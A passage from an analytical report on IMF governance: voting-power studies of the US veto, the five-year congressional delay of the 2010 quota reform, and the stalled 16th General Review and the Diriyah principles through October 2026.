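|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 50.0% | 76.4% | 76.4% | 16.7% |
| 60% | 21.9% | 98.3% | 27.6% | 41.1% |
| 70% | 3.2% | 99.99% | 3.3% | 79.4% |
| 85% | 0.001% | 100% | 0.001% | 99.8% |

When a decision requires 85 percent of the vote, the United States can defeat any proposal, but only about one coalition in 80,000 can pass one. Leech concluded that Keynes had been right and that the high threshold reduces American influence. He recommended simple majorities for all decisions and advised the United States to support them.

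Leech also calculated the weights that would give each member power equal to its share of the votes. His method starts with trial weights and calculates each member's power. It then raises the weights of members with too little power, lowers those of members with too much, and repeats until each member's power matches its share. The United States would need only 14.06 percent of the votes under a simple majority, but nearly 70 percent under an 85 percent rule.

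Petróczy kept the weights fixed at current votes and calculated the Banzhaf index of all 191 members for every threshold from 50 to 87 percent. She then compared members' power with their weight using the square root of the sum of squared gaps, the sum of absolute gaps, and the largest ratio, in either direction, between any member's power and its weight.

When proposals needed 50 percent of the votes to pass, the United States had 23.26 percent of the power over decisions. At 85 percent, the United States, Japan, China and Germany each had 2.91 percent. By the first two measures, members' power most closely matched their voting weights at a threshold of about 58 percent. The United States then had 16.94 percent of the power, close to its weight. By the ratio measure, the match was closest at 60 percent, where no member's power differed from its weight by more than a factor of 1.149. The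 drawback of a 58 percent threshold is that only 26 percent of coalitions could pass a proposal, compared with about half under a simple majority.

Petróczy treats the quota increase agreed in 2023 as already in force. This does not affect her results, because she uses members' current votes. Her suggestion that thresholds are easier to change than weights is more doubtful for the IMF, because its charter sets the thresholds and the United States could block an amendment to change them.

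Both studies count every coalition as equally likely. In practice, governments negotiate first and vote on proposals that already have wide support. Leech's figures imply that Japan could defeat nearly every winning coalition when an 85 percent majority is required. Yet Japan, with roughly 6 percent of the votes, could not have defeated the 2008 reform alone, because about 87 percent would have remained in favour.

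Estimates of voting power also change when researchers account for which governments are likely to vote together. Aleskerov and colleagues (2008), whose work Petróczy reviews, found that at high thresholds the Netherlands' constituency had more power on the Executive Board than the United States. Constituencies can also distort power in other ways. *A New Analysis of A Priori Voting Power in the IMF*, by Leech and Leech (2013), treats each constituency as a small voting body within the Executive Board. On that model, Belgium and the Netherlands have disproportionately large power.

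Leech accepts that his indices ignore what governments want, and defends them as tools for designing institutions, not for predicting behaviour. Used for design, they show that a high threshold makes every proposal harder to pass, but they do not show that the United States would gain by giving up its veto. That depends on whether it cares more about making changes or preventing them. A government content with the present rules loses little when they are hard to change.

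### How the veto limits reform

Colodenco and colleagues quote the economist Paulo Nogueira Batista Jr. as saying that "veto power is used to protect veto power." If all other members raised their quotas by about 12 percent and the United States did not, its share would fall to 15 percent and it would lose the veto. But the others cannot raise their quotas without American support.

Proposals to increase basic votes face the same limit. If basic votes make up a share b of all votes, the United States' share is:

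US share of votes = US quota share × (1 − b) + b/191

With a quota share of 17.42 percent, the United States reaches the 15 percent line when b is about 14.3 percent. Hirschel-Burns and Zucker-Marques give the same figure as the largest share of basic votes that would preserve the veto. They also consider 11 percent, roughly the level when the Fund began. Applying the formula to other members, with quotas unchanged, gives these shares of the vote:

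| | Basic votes at 5.502% | At 11% | At 14.3% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| United States | 16.49% | 15.56% | 15.01% |
| China | 6.08% | 5.75% | 5.56% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa (45 members) | 4.6% | 5.7% | 6.4% |
| Tuvalu | 0.03% | 0.06% | 0.08% |

Even the largest increase in basic votes that keeps the US veto would leave sub-Saharan Africa with less than half the votes of the United States. It would also reduce China's share, which is already far below what the quota formula implies. Hirschel-Burns and Zucker-Marques suggest combining more basic votes with a special quota increase for China, but that quota increase would also dilute the American share. With basic votes at 11 percent, the United States could lose little more than half a percentage point before losing its veto, so small countries and China would be competing for that margin.

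Increasing basic votes would also require amending the charter. When the 2008 amendment that set the present percentage took effect, 117 members had accepted it, according to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendments of the Articles of Agreement*.

A new quota formula would have to respect the same limit. Hirschel-Burns and Zucker-Marques favour this one:

Calculated quota share = (0.85 × GDP + 0.15 × variability)^0.903

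The proposal would drop openness and reserves from the quota formula, give PPP slightly more weight in the GDP figure, and compress the shares more strongly. If members applied it in full, emerging and developing countries other than China would hold 36.2 percent of quotas, up from 32.04 percent. The United States would stay above 15 percent and China below it. Members could therefore redistribute a good deal of quota share without ending the US veto, but only if other rich countries accepted smaller shares.

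Other reformers would change how the Fund counts votes. In *Bridging the democratic deficit*, Chowla, Oatham and Wren (2007) warned that a new quota formula could reduce developing countries' influence even if basic votes increased, and they proposed a double majority. In the version Petróczy attributes to Rapkin and Strand (2006), a proposal would need a majority of both member states and weighted votes.

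A double majority would let small countries together block ordinary loans, which they cannot do now. The United States would keep its veto as long as the largest decisions still needed 85 percent of the weighted votes.

### The case for and against the veto

Defenders can argue that the veto has kept the Fund's largest contributor committed. The United States contributes more than a sixth of all quotas, and its legislators have long cared about keeping control. In 1976 the House of Representatives added a clause to the bill on the second amendment to the Fund's Articles of Agreement. It directed the Fund's American governor to oppose a proposed council of ministers if the United States would have a smaller vote there than in the Fund. The Congressional Research Service told Congress in *IMF Reforms* (2015) that the 2010 reform would slightly reduce the American share but preserve its "unique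 veto power", and the Treasury gave similar assurances.

A 2007 economic model by Blomberg and Broz, summarised by Petróczy, offers some support. In the model, the Fund is a form of global insurance that rich countries finance for poorer ones, and rich countries contribute more willingly when their money brings them control. But this is an argument for weighted votes in general, and a country could have a large say without a veto. The assurances to Congress show that American politicians value the veto, but they do not prove that the United States would have left the Fund, or paid less, without it.

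A high threshold can also be defended regardless of who holds the veto. The Fund depends on its members to carry out its decisions, and Gold argued that if 85 percent of the votes supported a recommendation on exchange rates, most countries would probably follow it. A high threshold also protects a minority of contributors from a majority that might want to sell the Fund's gold or change the value of their claims. These arguments justify requiring broad consent, but they do not justify a threshold that allows exactly one country to block a decision by itself.

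Critics object that one government can block a change that nearly all the others support, as the long delay to the 2010 reform showed. They also think the veto threatens the Fund's legitimacy. A group of academics and experts wrote to the IMF's governors asking them to end the veto, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *IMF boardroom crisis* (2010). One expert, David Woodward, went further and called for abolishing economically weighted voting at both the IMF and the World Bank.

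The case against the veto is strongest for changes to the distribution of votes, because a member can use it to preserve its own rank after the economic facts behind that rank have changed. A veto over gold sales is easier to defend, since it lets a member protect an asset it helped pay for. The IMF's rules require an 85 percent majority for both.

### What the veto cannot do

The United States can block a decision that needs 85 percent of the votes, but to pass one it needs partners with another 68.5 percent. It has no veto over ordinary loans, which need only a simple majority of the votes cast. If all members voted, it would need partners with about a third of the total votes to approve or defeat a loan.

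The G7 countries hold 41.2 percent of the votes, which is not enough for a majority. With Spain, the Netherlands, Korea, Australia, Belgium and Switzerland, they would have 50.5 percent. Rich countries can therefore outvote borrowers if they agree. These totals count each member separately, but directors on the Executive Board cast the votes of whole constituencies.

In *Voting Share Reform at the IMF*, Weisbrot and Johnston (2016) think that the United States has more influence than its formal veto suggests. By their count, members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, held about 63 percent of the votes after the 2010 reform took effect. They argue that European governments usually let the US Treasury take the lead on loans outside Europe because they seldom disagree with it.

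They also cite the choice of a new managing director in 2000. By custom the job goes to a European, and Germany nominated its deputy finance minister, Caio Koch-Weser. The United States opposed him, and the nomination failed. This episode is better evidence of informal influence than their broader claim about loans, which is hard to test because the Executive Board usually decides by consensus.

Weisbrot and Johnston doubt that modest changes in voting shares would make much difference, because developing countries rarely use the votes they already have to oppose the United States and its allies. They contrast this with the World Trade Organization (WTO), where developing countries formed blocs and won concessions on drug patents and access to medicines, even though rich countries had largely written the rules. The WTO decides by consensus, which gives small members more leverage, but Weisbrot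 and Johnston attribute those successes mainly to how well the countries organised.

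## The 2010 quota reform and the wait for Congress

In December 2010 the IMF's members agreed to double its quotas and shift some voting weight to rising economies. The United States had brokered the deal, which preserved its veto. Even so, the deal took effect only in January 2016, because American law required Congress to approve it, and Congress took five years to do so.

### What members agreed

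The Europeans and the emerging economies had been deadlocked over quotas. According to a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, US Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner gathered the main parties in a room at a meeting of G20 finance ministers in October 2010 and settled the matter. The resulting package completed the IMF's 14th General Review of Quotas. Governors with 95.32 percent of the votes had approved it by the time the ballot closed on 15 December (IMF 2010).

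Total quotas would rise from SDR 238.4 billion to SDR 476.8 billion. Lenders would cut their credit lines under the New Arrangements to Borrow (NAB) to match, so the Fund's permanent resources would grow but its total resources would not. The increase would also shift members' shares, because some quotas would grow faster than others. China's quota would more than triple, while Saudi Arabia's would rise by 43 percent.

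The figures below come from the IMF's member-by-member table, *Illustration of Proposed Quota and Voting Shares*. The "before" columns show shares as if the 2008 reform were already in force, so the changes come from the 2010 agreement alone.

| Member | Quota share before (%) | Quota share after (%) | Change (points) | Voting share before (%) | Voting share after (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
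| United States | 17.67 | 17.41 | −0.26 | 16.73 | 16.48 |
| China | 4.00 | 6.39 | +2.40 | 3.81 | 6.07 |
| Brazil | 1.78 | 2.32 | +0.53 | 1.71 | 2.22 |
| India | 2.44 | 2.75 | +0.31 | 2.34 | 2.63 |
| Russia | 2.49 | 2.71 | +0.21 | 2.39 | 2.59 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2.93 | 2.10 | −0.83 | 2.80 | 2.01 |
| Belgium | 1.93 | 1.34 | −0.59 | 1.86 | 1.30 |
| Germany | 6.11 | 5.59 | −0.52 | 5.80 | 5.31 |
| Canada | 2.67 | 2.31 | −0.36 | 2.55 | 2.21 |

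China would move from sixth place to third, and India and Brazil would enter the top ten. Dominique Strauss-Kahn, then the Fund's managing director, told IMF reporters that the order of members was now "really the ranking they have in the global economy". He overstated the match, because the Fund had based its calculations on 2008 data, which were eight years old by the time the reform took effect. By then China had the world's second-largest economy, with 12.7 percent of global GDP in 2013 against Japan's 6.6 percent, but it still ranked below Japan in quotas.

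The package also included an amendment to the Fund's charter that would make all Executive Board directors elected. At the time, the five members with the largest quotas each appointed a director, and the rest of the membership elected the other 19. Appointed directors had the same powers as elected ones but could represent only one country. Wade and Vestergaard (2015), in *Why is the IMF at an impasse, and what can be done*, give two reasons governments cared about the change. All-elected seats would make it easier for European countries to share them. The change would also spare Britain and France an awkward contest over an appointed seat, because they insisted on equal quotas and China's rise to third place would have pushed one of them out of the top five.

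Advanced European countries separately promised to give up two of their board seats. They needed no legislation to do this, and started in November 2012, when Belgium and the Netherlands merged their seats. By Wade and Vestergaard's count, Europe had given up one and two-thirds seats by 2015, with fractions for seats that countries held in turn. Much of this went to Turkey and to eastern European countries that the Fund classes as emerging markets, so the change did little for Asia, Africa or Latin America.

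Members also promised to review the quota formula by January 2013 and to complete the 15th General Review by January 2014, two years early. Countries that gained less than they wanted in 2010 could therefore see the agreement as a first step.

### Why six points became 2.8

The IMF (2010) announced that more than 6 percent of quota shares would shift to "dynamic" emerging and developing countries, and more than 6 percent from over-represented members to under-represented ones. The two figures describe largely the same movement, so they cannot be added together. They also say little about how far the balance moved between rich countries and the rest, which the Fund's own table shows to be much less:

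| Shift in quota shares under the 2010 agreement | Points |
|---|---:|
| To under-represented members, rich or poor | 6.2 |
| To dynamic emerging and developing countries | 6.0 |
| To emerging and developing countries as a whole | 2.8 |

The gap comes from the definition of "dynamic". The Fund used the word for emerging and developing countries that were under-represented according to the quota formula, plus some others whose share of world GDP at purchasing power parity exceeded their quota share. This group gained 6.0 percentage points of quota share. Other emerging and developing countries, such as Saudi Arabia, Venezuela, Argentina and Nigeria, together lost 3.2 points. Advanced economies lost 2.8, falling from 60.5 to 57.7 percent of quotas. More than half of the shift to dynamic countries therefore came from other emerging and developing countries.

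China alone gained 2.4 of the 2.8 points. In this table the Fund also counted Korea and Singapore as emerging economies, and they gained another 0.6 points. The combined share of the remaining emerging and developing countries fell slightly, although Brazil, Mexico, Turkey and India each gained. Of the Fund's 187 members at the time, 61 would gain quota share, 49 would keep the same share, and 77 would lose some.

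The larger figure has often been used in place of the smaller one. The Congressional Research Service's *IMF Quota and Governance Reforms* (2015), a briefing written as Congress prepared to vote, put the shift to emerging and developing countries at 6 percent of quotas and votes. Members of Congress who worried about American influence were therefore seeing a figure more than twice the net change.

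### Two conditions for entry into force

The governors' vote did not put the reform into effect. Members then had to accept the amendment on the Executive Board and consent to their own quota increases, and each step had its own threshold. The Congressional Research Service recorded how far they had got by early 2015:

| Step | What it required | Position in early 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment on the Executive Board | Acceptance by three-fifths of members (113 of 188) with 85 percent of the votes | 146 members with 77.07 percent of the votes |
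| Quota increase | Consent by members with 70 percent of quotas, and the amendment already in force | 163 members with 80.17 percent of quotas |

Members had met the 70 percent requirement without the United States, but they could not meet the 85 percent requirement without it because all the other members together held only 83.25 percent of the votes. An amendment that made no practical difference to American representation therefore also delayed the quota increase.

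The United States insisted on linking the two in 2010, according to Wade and Vestergaard, who interviewed executive directors and Fund staff. If quotas had doubled before Congress approved the American increase, the US quota would have stayed at about SDR 42 billion in a Fund of SDR 436 billion, which is less than 10 percent of the total and too little for a veto. The link also let the United States put pressure on the Europeans, because Washington could delay the quota increase if they were slow to give up seats.

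American law was the other obstacle. The U.S. Code's *Congressional authorization needed for certain actions* bars the president and any agency from consenting to a change in the US quota or accepting an amendment to the Fund's charter, among other steps, unless Congress authorises it by law. The administration could therefore vote for the reform in December 2010, but it could not carry out the US part without Congress.

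### Five years of waiting

Members had promised their best efforts to finish the reform by the Fund's annual meeting in October 2012. They missed that date, at first more because the US administration held back than because Congress refused. Stuenkel (2012), a scholar of the emerging powers, wrote that the administration feared a backlash before the November elections and was unwilling to put the matter to a vote. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration had sought legislation since the agreement but made no formal budget request until 2013, for the 2014 fiscal year. By then, more than two years of the five-year wait had passed.

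The later stages of the reform began to slip too. Members missed the January 2013 deadline for reviewing the formula, as the Bretton Woods Project's *US deadlock stalls IMF governance reform* (2013) reported. In March 2013 almost 100 policymakers and academics urged Congress to ratify, warning that further delay would damage American credibility, according to Stuenkel (2013), in *How long can the United States hold back IMF reform?*

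Congress turned down the budget request in January 2014, when negotiators left the reform out of a $1.01 trillion spending bill. Treasury Secretary Jack Lew had made what he called a "full-court press" for it. Institutional Investor's *Washington Infighting Thwarts IMF Reform Agenda* relayed a report that the Senate Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, had persuaded colleagues to withhold the money until the administration dropped a proposed tax rule. The rule would have restricted political activity by tax-exempt groups, and many Republicans thought it was aimed at conservatives.

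The next attempt came within weeks, as Russia was taking over Crimea. President Obama asked Senate Democrats to include the IMF provisions in a bill to help Ukraine. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved the combined bill by 14 votes to 3, and the full Senate voted 78 to 17 to advance it. The Democratic leader, Harry Reid, then removed the IMF provisions because, he said, they were "headed to nowhere in the House", according to The Hill's *Reid drops Ukraine demands*. Christine Lagarde, who had succeeded Strauss-Kahn, said she was "utterly disappointed" in an IMF statement (2014).

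Supporters of the reform disagreed about linking it to aid for Ukraine. Steil and Walker, in *IMF Reform and Ukraine*, argued that the link had angered Republicans and delayed aid for no benefit, since Ukraine could borrow just as much from the Fund without the reform.

In April 2014 the G20 gave the United States until the end of the year to approve the reform. If it missed the deadline, the G20 would ask the Fund to look for a way forward without it, according to Global Dashboard's *G20 gives U.S. until end of year on IMF reform* (2014). In December Congress passed another spending law without the reform, and Lagarde asked her staff to prepare alternatives.

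None of the alternatives worked well. Truman (2015), in *What Next for the IMF?*, counted four failed attempts in Congress and set out four options:

- The Fund could keep waiting for Congress.
- Members could negotiate a new and larger package, then wait for Congress to approve that.
- They could bypass Congress, at the risk that the United States would lose its veto.
- They could put new money and new voting rules into a separate structure, possibly without the United States.

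One proposal for bypassing Congress was to separate the quota increase from the amendment. Its advocates suggested that other members could promise not to hold votes on decisions needing an 85 percent majority until the United States had caught up. Many directors and staff told Wade and Vestergaard that the United States would never exchange a legal veto for a gentlemen's agreement. Separating the two parts also required 85 percent of the votes, so the United States could block it.

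Members could instead have agreed to a quota increase for the most under-represented countries that was small enough to preserve the American veto. Some directors feared that Congress would then see even less reason to ratify the full reform. The Fund's steering committee nonetheless asked the Executive Board for an interim solution by the end of June 2015. *It's Not Over until It's Over* (Carmichael 2015) reports that the committee's chairman, Agustín Carstens of Mexico's central bank, called all the options "suboptimal".

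Congressional leaders ended the wait by including the reform in the 2016 budget, a spending package of about $1.1 trillion. The House passed the package by 316 votes to 113 and the Senate by 65 to 33. Obama signed it on 18 December 2015, according to *Public Law 114-113, Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2016* (2015), a summary by AILA, an association of immigration lawyers. The votes are almost no evidence of how much support the IMF had, because the law funded most of the federal government.

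The amendment entered into force on 26 January 2016, thirty-nine months late. By then members with close to 98 percent of quotas had consented to their increases, and the Fund expected most to pay within a month, according to the IMF's *Historic Quota and Governance Reforms Become Effective* (2016).

### What opponents objected to

The administration's main argument was that the reform would cost nothing new. It would move money the United States had already committed from the NAB to its quota. The Congressional Research Service's figures from December 2015 bear this out:

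| US commitment to the IMF ($ billion) | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Quota | 58.5 | 115.2 |
| New Arrangements to Borrow | 95.9 | 39.1 |
| Total | 154.4 | 154.3 |

House Republicans were unimpressed, and Harold Rogers, who chaired the appropriations committee, called the $63 billion transfer "a huge monetary item", according to the Associated Press' *Administration fails in bid to win IMF funding* (2014). By the end of 2015 the amount had fallen to $56.7 billion, mostly because the dollar had risen against the SDR. His objection was weak as a complaint about new spending, since the money was being transferred, but even a transfer could require an appropriation because Congress had treated IMF commitments since 2009 like loans that might not be repaid. In 2009 it set aside about $5 billion against some $108 billion in new commitments.

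Opponents had a better argument about control. The Fund could draw on the NAB only after lenders with 85 percent of the commitments agreed to activate it, and the United States could block activation. Once the money was part of a quota, a simple majority of the Executive Board could approve lending it. Total US commitments would stay the same, but the United States would give up a veto over the use of about a third of them.

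Roberts (2015), in *IMF Reformers Hold Congress in Contempt*, made this case for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. He accepted that the package contained "some useful adjustments to voting rights", but he opposed losing the power to stop loans to governments that had spent too much. He wanted the Fund to separate that change from the voting adjustments.

Many Republicans also disliked the Fund's lending in Europe. Jeb Hensarling, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, said that many Americans questioned the use of their money to "bail out other countries" (The Washington Times, 2014). Almost 80 percent of IMF lending in March 2015 was for European countries, notably Greece and Ukraine. Others argued that the Fund already had enough money through the NAB and bilateral loans.

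Some objections concerned the countries that would gain votes. The Congressional Research Service told Congress that sceptics doubted whether emerging economies supported the norms of the international financial institutions, and feared these countries would favour policies further from American ones. During the Ukraine debate, Senators Marco Rubio and Rand Paul pointed out that Russia's quota share would rise from 2.5 to 2.7 percent. Rubio argued that this would give Putin's government something it wanted, according to Inter Press Service.

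### What Congress obtained in return

The most important of the conditions Congress attached in 2015 concerned loans to heavily indebted countries. In 2010, to help Greece, the Fund had created a "systemic exemption", which let it make an unusually large loan to a country whose debt might be unsustainable, provided that refusing the loan could endanger other economies. Before the transfer to the US quota could go ahead, the Treasury had to certify that it had taken all necessary steps to seek an end to the exemption. The Fund abolished it within about a year, as the U.S. Treasury (2016) reported to Congress.

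The economist John Taylor had proposed this trade, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *IMF Reform Moves Forward* (2015), whose author had supported the exemption but thought ending it was a small concession. Congress had in effect used its consent to a voting reform to change a lending rule. But IMF staff already favoured removing the exemption, and the Center for Global Development's *For the IMF Package in the Omnibus Budget, a Sigh of Relief* (2015) noted that the idea seemed to have wide support among members.

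Congress also recovered some of the control over money that its members had complained of losing. It set the remaining American credit line under the NAB to expire in December 2022, and later extended the date to 2025 and then to 2030. The U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* also requires the Treasury to certify, before the NAB becomes active again, that the Fund's capacity to lend without borrowed money is likely to fall below SDR 100 billion and that activation serves the strategic economic interest of the United States.

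The remaining conditions mostly required consultation and reporting. The American director had to consult Congress before approving very large loans. The Treasury had to justify such loans with an analysis of the borrower's debt and report each year on the Fund's lending and advice.

### How ratification shifts the cost of delay

The wait followed from an arrangement that could recur in other institutions. An executive negotiates and signs an agreement because it deals with foreign governments every week and values their goodwill, but the legislators who must ratify the agreement have little to gain from doing so. The IMF has "zero salience" in American domestic politics, as Wade and Vestergaard put it, so few voters reward a member of Congress for supporting it. A member can withhold consent at almost no political risk and ask for something else in return. The executive then has to decide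 whether the concession would be worse than the embarrassment abroad.

The delay mostly hurt countries other than the United States. From October 2012 to January 2016, China had 3.8 percent of the votes instead of the agreed 6.1 percent, while the United States had about 16.7 percent instead of 16.5. The Fund also put the 15th General Review on hold while it waited for the amendment (IMF 2015). In January 2015 Truman calculated that matching that year's world economy would require moving a further 5 percentage points of quota share from advanced to emerging economies, with about 80 percent of the shift going to China. The Lowy Institute cited his figures when the 2010 reform passed.

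The delay damaged the United States' reputation. Britain's Chancellor, George Osborne, called it a tragedy that Congress was blocking an agreement among all the members. The Lowy Institute's commentary on American leadership predicted that Washington would struggle to broker a larger reform after failing for so long to deliver this one. The Center for Global Development was more hopeful and expected American standing to recover. The Treasury and American diplomats bore the damage, and the legislators who could end the delay hardly felt it.

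Congress could hold up the whole Fund only because the United States had a large enough share of the votes to veto the amendment. Ratification alone does not cause such delays. By early 2015, 146 members had accepted the amendment, and many of them needed a vote in parliament. If the legislature of a small member had refused, the others could have gone ahead without it.

Careful drafting did not prevent the delay either. According to the Lowy Institute, negotiators designed the 2010 agreement to pass Congress easily, and the American side gave assurances that it would. The agreement kept the US veto, added nothing to total US commitments and reduced the US voting share by a quarter of a percentage point. It is hard to think of a realignment that would have required less of Congress, except one that also left American control over the NAB money unchanged.

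### Was the aim to hold China back?

Most of the evidence suggests that the reform was delayed because it got caught up in ordinary partisan bargaining. But a country waiting for its votes could easily have seen the delay as an effort to keep rising powers down, and DW's *US accepts IMF reforms* (2015) attributed it to Republicans who would accept no loss of relative American influence.

Edwin Truman, a former assistant Treasury secretary, told Institutional Investor in 2014 that the funding "did not fail on the merits". He said certain Republicans had used it as a bargaining chip and the administration would not give them what they wanted in return. Republicans' behaviour in the Ukraine debate fits his account. NPR (2014) reported that Bob Corker, the senior Republican on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, suggested that a deal on the tax rule might be "what pulls through the IMF piece".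 If the party had been determined to deny China votes, it would probably not have offered them in exchange for a change in American tax rules.

In the final terms, Congress demanded changes to lending rules, more reports and control over money, but it left the new voting shares exactly as members had agreed them in 2010. This also suggests that the shares were not its main concern. The Center for Global Development blamed the delay on "congressional indifference", which is consistent with a leading conservative critic being content with the changes to votes.

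Partisan bargaining does not fully explain the opposition, because opponents also had real objections to the Fund's loans and to the loss of control over American money. Rubio's argument about Russia shows that which countries gained could also matter, though he made it just after Russia annexed Crimea, and Russia's share would barely change.

Wade and Vestergaard suggest that the administration may have been content to let Congress take the blame for the delay, because it feared the 2010 agreement would lead to much larger transfers of votes. It had waited until 2013 to make a formal request, and its Treasury secretaries had done little in public to promote the reform. Other G7 governments may have been hiding behind the United States for the same reason, since most of them stood to lose share in later rounds. This is speculation, and the administration's attempts to get the reform approved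 in 2014 and its concessions in 2015 are some evidence against it. But an outsider could not easily have disproved it at the time, because a government that privately welcomes a delay can behave much like one that is powerless to end it.

Suspicion of China became a more plausible motive in 2019, when the United States opposed any quota increase. The Bretton Woods Project's *US blocks IMF voting rights redistribution* (2019) quotes a commentator who speculated that the United States did not want China to gain votes. This time the executive branch itself opposed the change, whereas in 2010 it had pressed reluctant Europeans to accept China's promotion.

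## Quota reviews since 2016

Countries that wanted larger quota shares could see the 2010 agreement as a first step, but members have concluded two General Reviews of Quotas since the reform took effect in 2016, and neither realigned shares. The next review, the 17th, is due by December 2028.

### The 15th Review

Members missed their January 2014 deadline for the 15th Review while the earlier reform awaited approval by the US Congress, and later set a new deadline of October 2019. Many emerging economies wanted larger quotas and a realignment. The United States opposed any increase, arguing that the Fund already had enough money, and its veto was enough to block one.

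The Fund still had to replace bilateral loans that would soon expire, and the United States supported replacing them with new loans. Members doubled the credit lines under the New Arrangements to Borrow (NAB) and arranged a new round of bilateral lending, which kept the Fund's total capacity about the same. Neither kind of loan carries votes on the Fund's boards, so members secured the money without renegotiating their shares. They left quotas and the formula to the 16th Review, due by December 2023.

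The American argument was reasonable with regard to lending. But a General Review also covers how quotas are distributed, and the Fund can have enough money even if its members' shares are wrong.

### A 50 percent increase for everyone

On 15 December 2023 the governors approved a 50% increase in every member's quota, as the IMF's *Sixteenth General Review of Quotas* (2023) proposed. Total quotas would rise to SDR 715.7 billion, or about $960 billion, according to Caixin Global (2025). The US quota would rise from SDR 82,994 million to SDR 124,491 million, and Tuvalu's from SDR 2.5 million to SDR 3.75 million.

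Because every quota grows in the same proportion, quota shares and voting shares do not change. NAB lenders would cut their credit lines in return, so quotas would replace some of the loans agreed in 2019.

Many members would have supported a realignment along with the increase, according to the IMF's account as reported by Context.ph, a Philippine news site. They settled for a request that the Executive Board develop "possible approaches" to realignment by June 2025, including a new quota formula, for use in the 17th Review.

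The 2023 deal raised every member's quota by the same percentage, which was easier to agree on because no government had to accept a smaller share. But shares normally change only when total quotas grow, so the deal also passed up a chance to realign them. Members that wanted a realignment agreed to pay in more money and received a promise of further talks.

### Why American consent is needed again

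No member's quota rises until members with at least 85 percent of total quotas, measured as of 7 November 2023, have consented in writing. By 29 October 2025, according to the IMF, 132 members with 72.78 percent had done so. They included China, India, Brazil, Russia and South Africa, but not the United States. The US quota share is 17.43 percent, which gives the following sums:

| | Share of total quotas (%) |
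|---|---:|
| The 132 members that had consented | 72.78 |
| The 58 other members apart from the United States | 9.79 |
| Every member except the United States | 82.57 |
| The 132 members plus the United States | 90.21 |

If every government except the United States consented, the total would still fall 2.43 percentage points short of the threshold. Even that is unrealistic, since Afghanistan, Myanmar and Venezuela were unable to consent at that stage. U.S. consent alone would put the increase over the threshold, without Italy, Mexico, Argentina or the other members that had not yet consented.

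The United States can block the 2023 quota increase more directly than it could the 2010 one, which it could hold up only because members had linked it to an amendment of the Fund's charter. Members made no such link in 2023 but raised the threshold for consent from 70 to 85 percent.

The higher threshold protects the United States from losing its veto through its own delay. If the other members' quotas had grown by half while the US quota stayed the same, the US quota share would have dropped to about 12.3 percent, too little for a veto.

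The reduction in the NAB separately requires the agreement of lenders with at least 90 percent of the credit lines. By the same date, 38 of the 40 lenders, with 83.90 percent, had agreed. The United States was one of the two that had not. If the 90 percent is reached but a lender has not agreed by the deadline, its own credit line stays as it was. This rule prevents a small lender from holding up the rest, but not one as large as the United States.

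### Four extensions

The original deadline for consent was 15 November 2024. As it approached, the Bretton Woods Project (2024), a group that monitors the Fund and the World Bank, already doubted that the United States would ratify in time. The IMF extended the deadline that month and has done so every six months since:

| Executive Board decision | New deadline |
|---|---|
| 8 November 2024 | 15 May 2025 |
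| 9 May 2025 | 15 November 2025 |
| 7 November 2025 | 15 May 2026 |
| 8 May 2026 | 15 November 2026 |

On 14 October 2026, a month before the latest deadline, the US Treasury was still seeking approval from Congress. It is not clear whether Congress has since acted or the Board has granted a fifth extension. Another extension would be easy to grant. According to the IMF, it needs only a majority of the votes cast, and the governors' resolution lets the Board extend the period as it sees fit. For the 2010 increase, the Board granted six-month extensions from 2011 to 2019 for members that had not yet consented, continuing long after the increase had taken effect. Two members still had not consented in October 2025.

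In its budget request for fiscal 2026, the US administration asked Congress to approve the 16th Review, according to the Bretton Woods Committee's *BWC Backgrounder*. The journalist David Lawder reported that the spending bill covering Treasury programmes passed in early March 2026 without that approval. The administration then repeated the request deep in an appendix to the budget for fiscal 2027.

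The Bretton Woods Committee's *The President’s FY27 Budget Request and the International Financial Institutions* describes the proposal as an exchange of assets, in which the US quota would rise and the US credit line under the NAB would shrink. The Treasury puts the budget cost at zero. The Obama administration made much the same case for the 2010 reform and took years to persuade Congress.

The quota increase came up in the House again in June 2026, in an amendment to the defence bill for 2027. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The bill was not yet law, and it is uncertain whether the final version will deal with the IMF at all.

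Delay harms the rising economies less directly than it did after 2010, because the pending increase would not raise any country's share. But it could also hold up the next round, because a US administration that cannot get an equal increase through Congress will find it hard to promise a realignment.

Congress is also under little financial pressure. The Fund told members in October 2025 that it had adequate resources, since 36 lenders with about 86 percent of its bilateral credit had agreed to keep their loans available until the new quotas take effect. Six lenders had not yet ratified their extensions, which reduced the Fund's lending capacity by about 2 percent. A firmer deadline may come at the end of 2027, when 29 of the 36 extensions expire even if the quota increase has not taken effect.

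### From a new formula to a set of principles

The promise made in 2023 soon became less demanding. In October 2024 the International Monetary and Financial Committee (IMFC), the ministers and central bankers who steer the Fund, repeated the June 2025 target for developing approaches to quota realignment. In April 2025 its members issued the Diriyah Declaration, which proposed to move in stages, starting with a set of general principles.

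The IMFC (2025) confirmed in October that the principles would be ready by the spring meetings of 2026. The Executive Board considered them on 6 April 2026, and the IMFC endorsed them later that month as the Diriyah Guiding Principles for Quota and Governance Reforms. Members had replaced a deadline for approaches to realignment with a later deadline for principles to guide the discussion. The principles contain no formula, target shares or timetable.

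Most of the eight principles restate settled positions, such as that the Fund should rely mainly on quotas, but some are more pointed. Under one, quota decisions should stay "firmly anchored in IMF governing bodies", whereas finance ministers struck the 2010 bargain at a G20 meeting. Another commits all members to carry out agreed reforms in a timely manner but sets no penalty. It plainly applies to the United States and the 16th Review.

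The fifth principle, on quota shares, matters most. In the IMF's text, changes in shares should better reflect members' positions in the world economy, "which should reduce representation gaps", and protect the poorest members. Members should also avoid "excessive change" in any one country's share, up or down, in a single review.

These aims conflict, most of all for China, whose share would more than double if members closed its gap at once. If members capped a country's gain in one review at the 2.40 percentage points China gained in 2010, China would need four reviews to close its present gap of 8.21 points, assuming its calculated share did not change. At five-year intervals, the fourth review would be due in December 2043.

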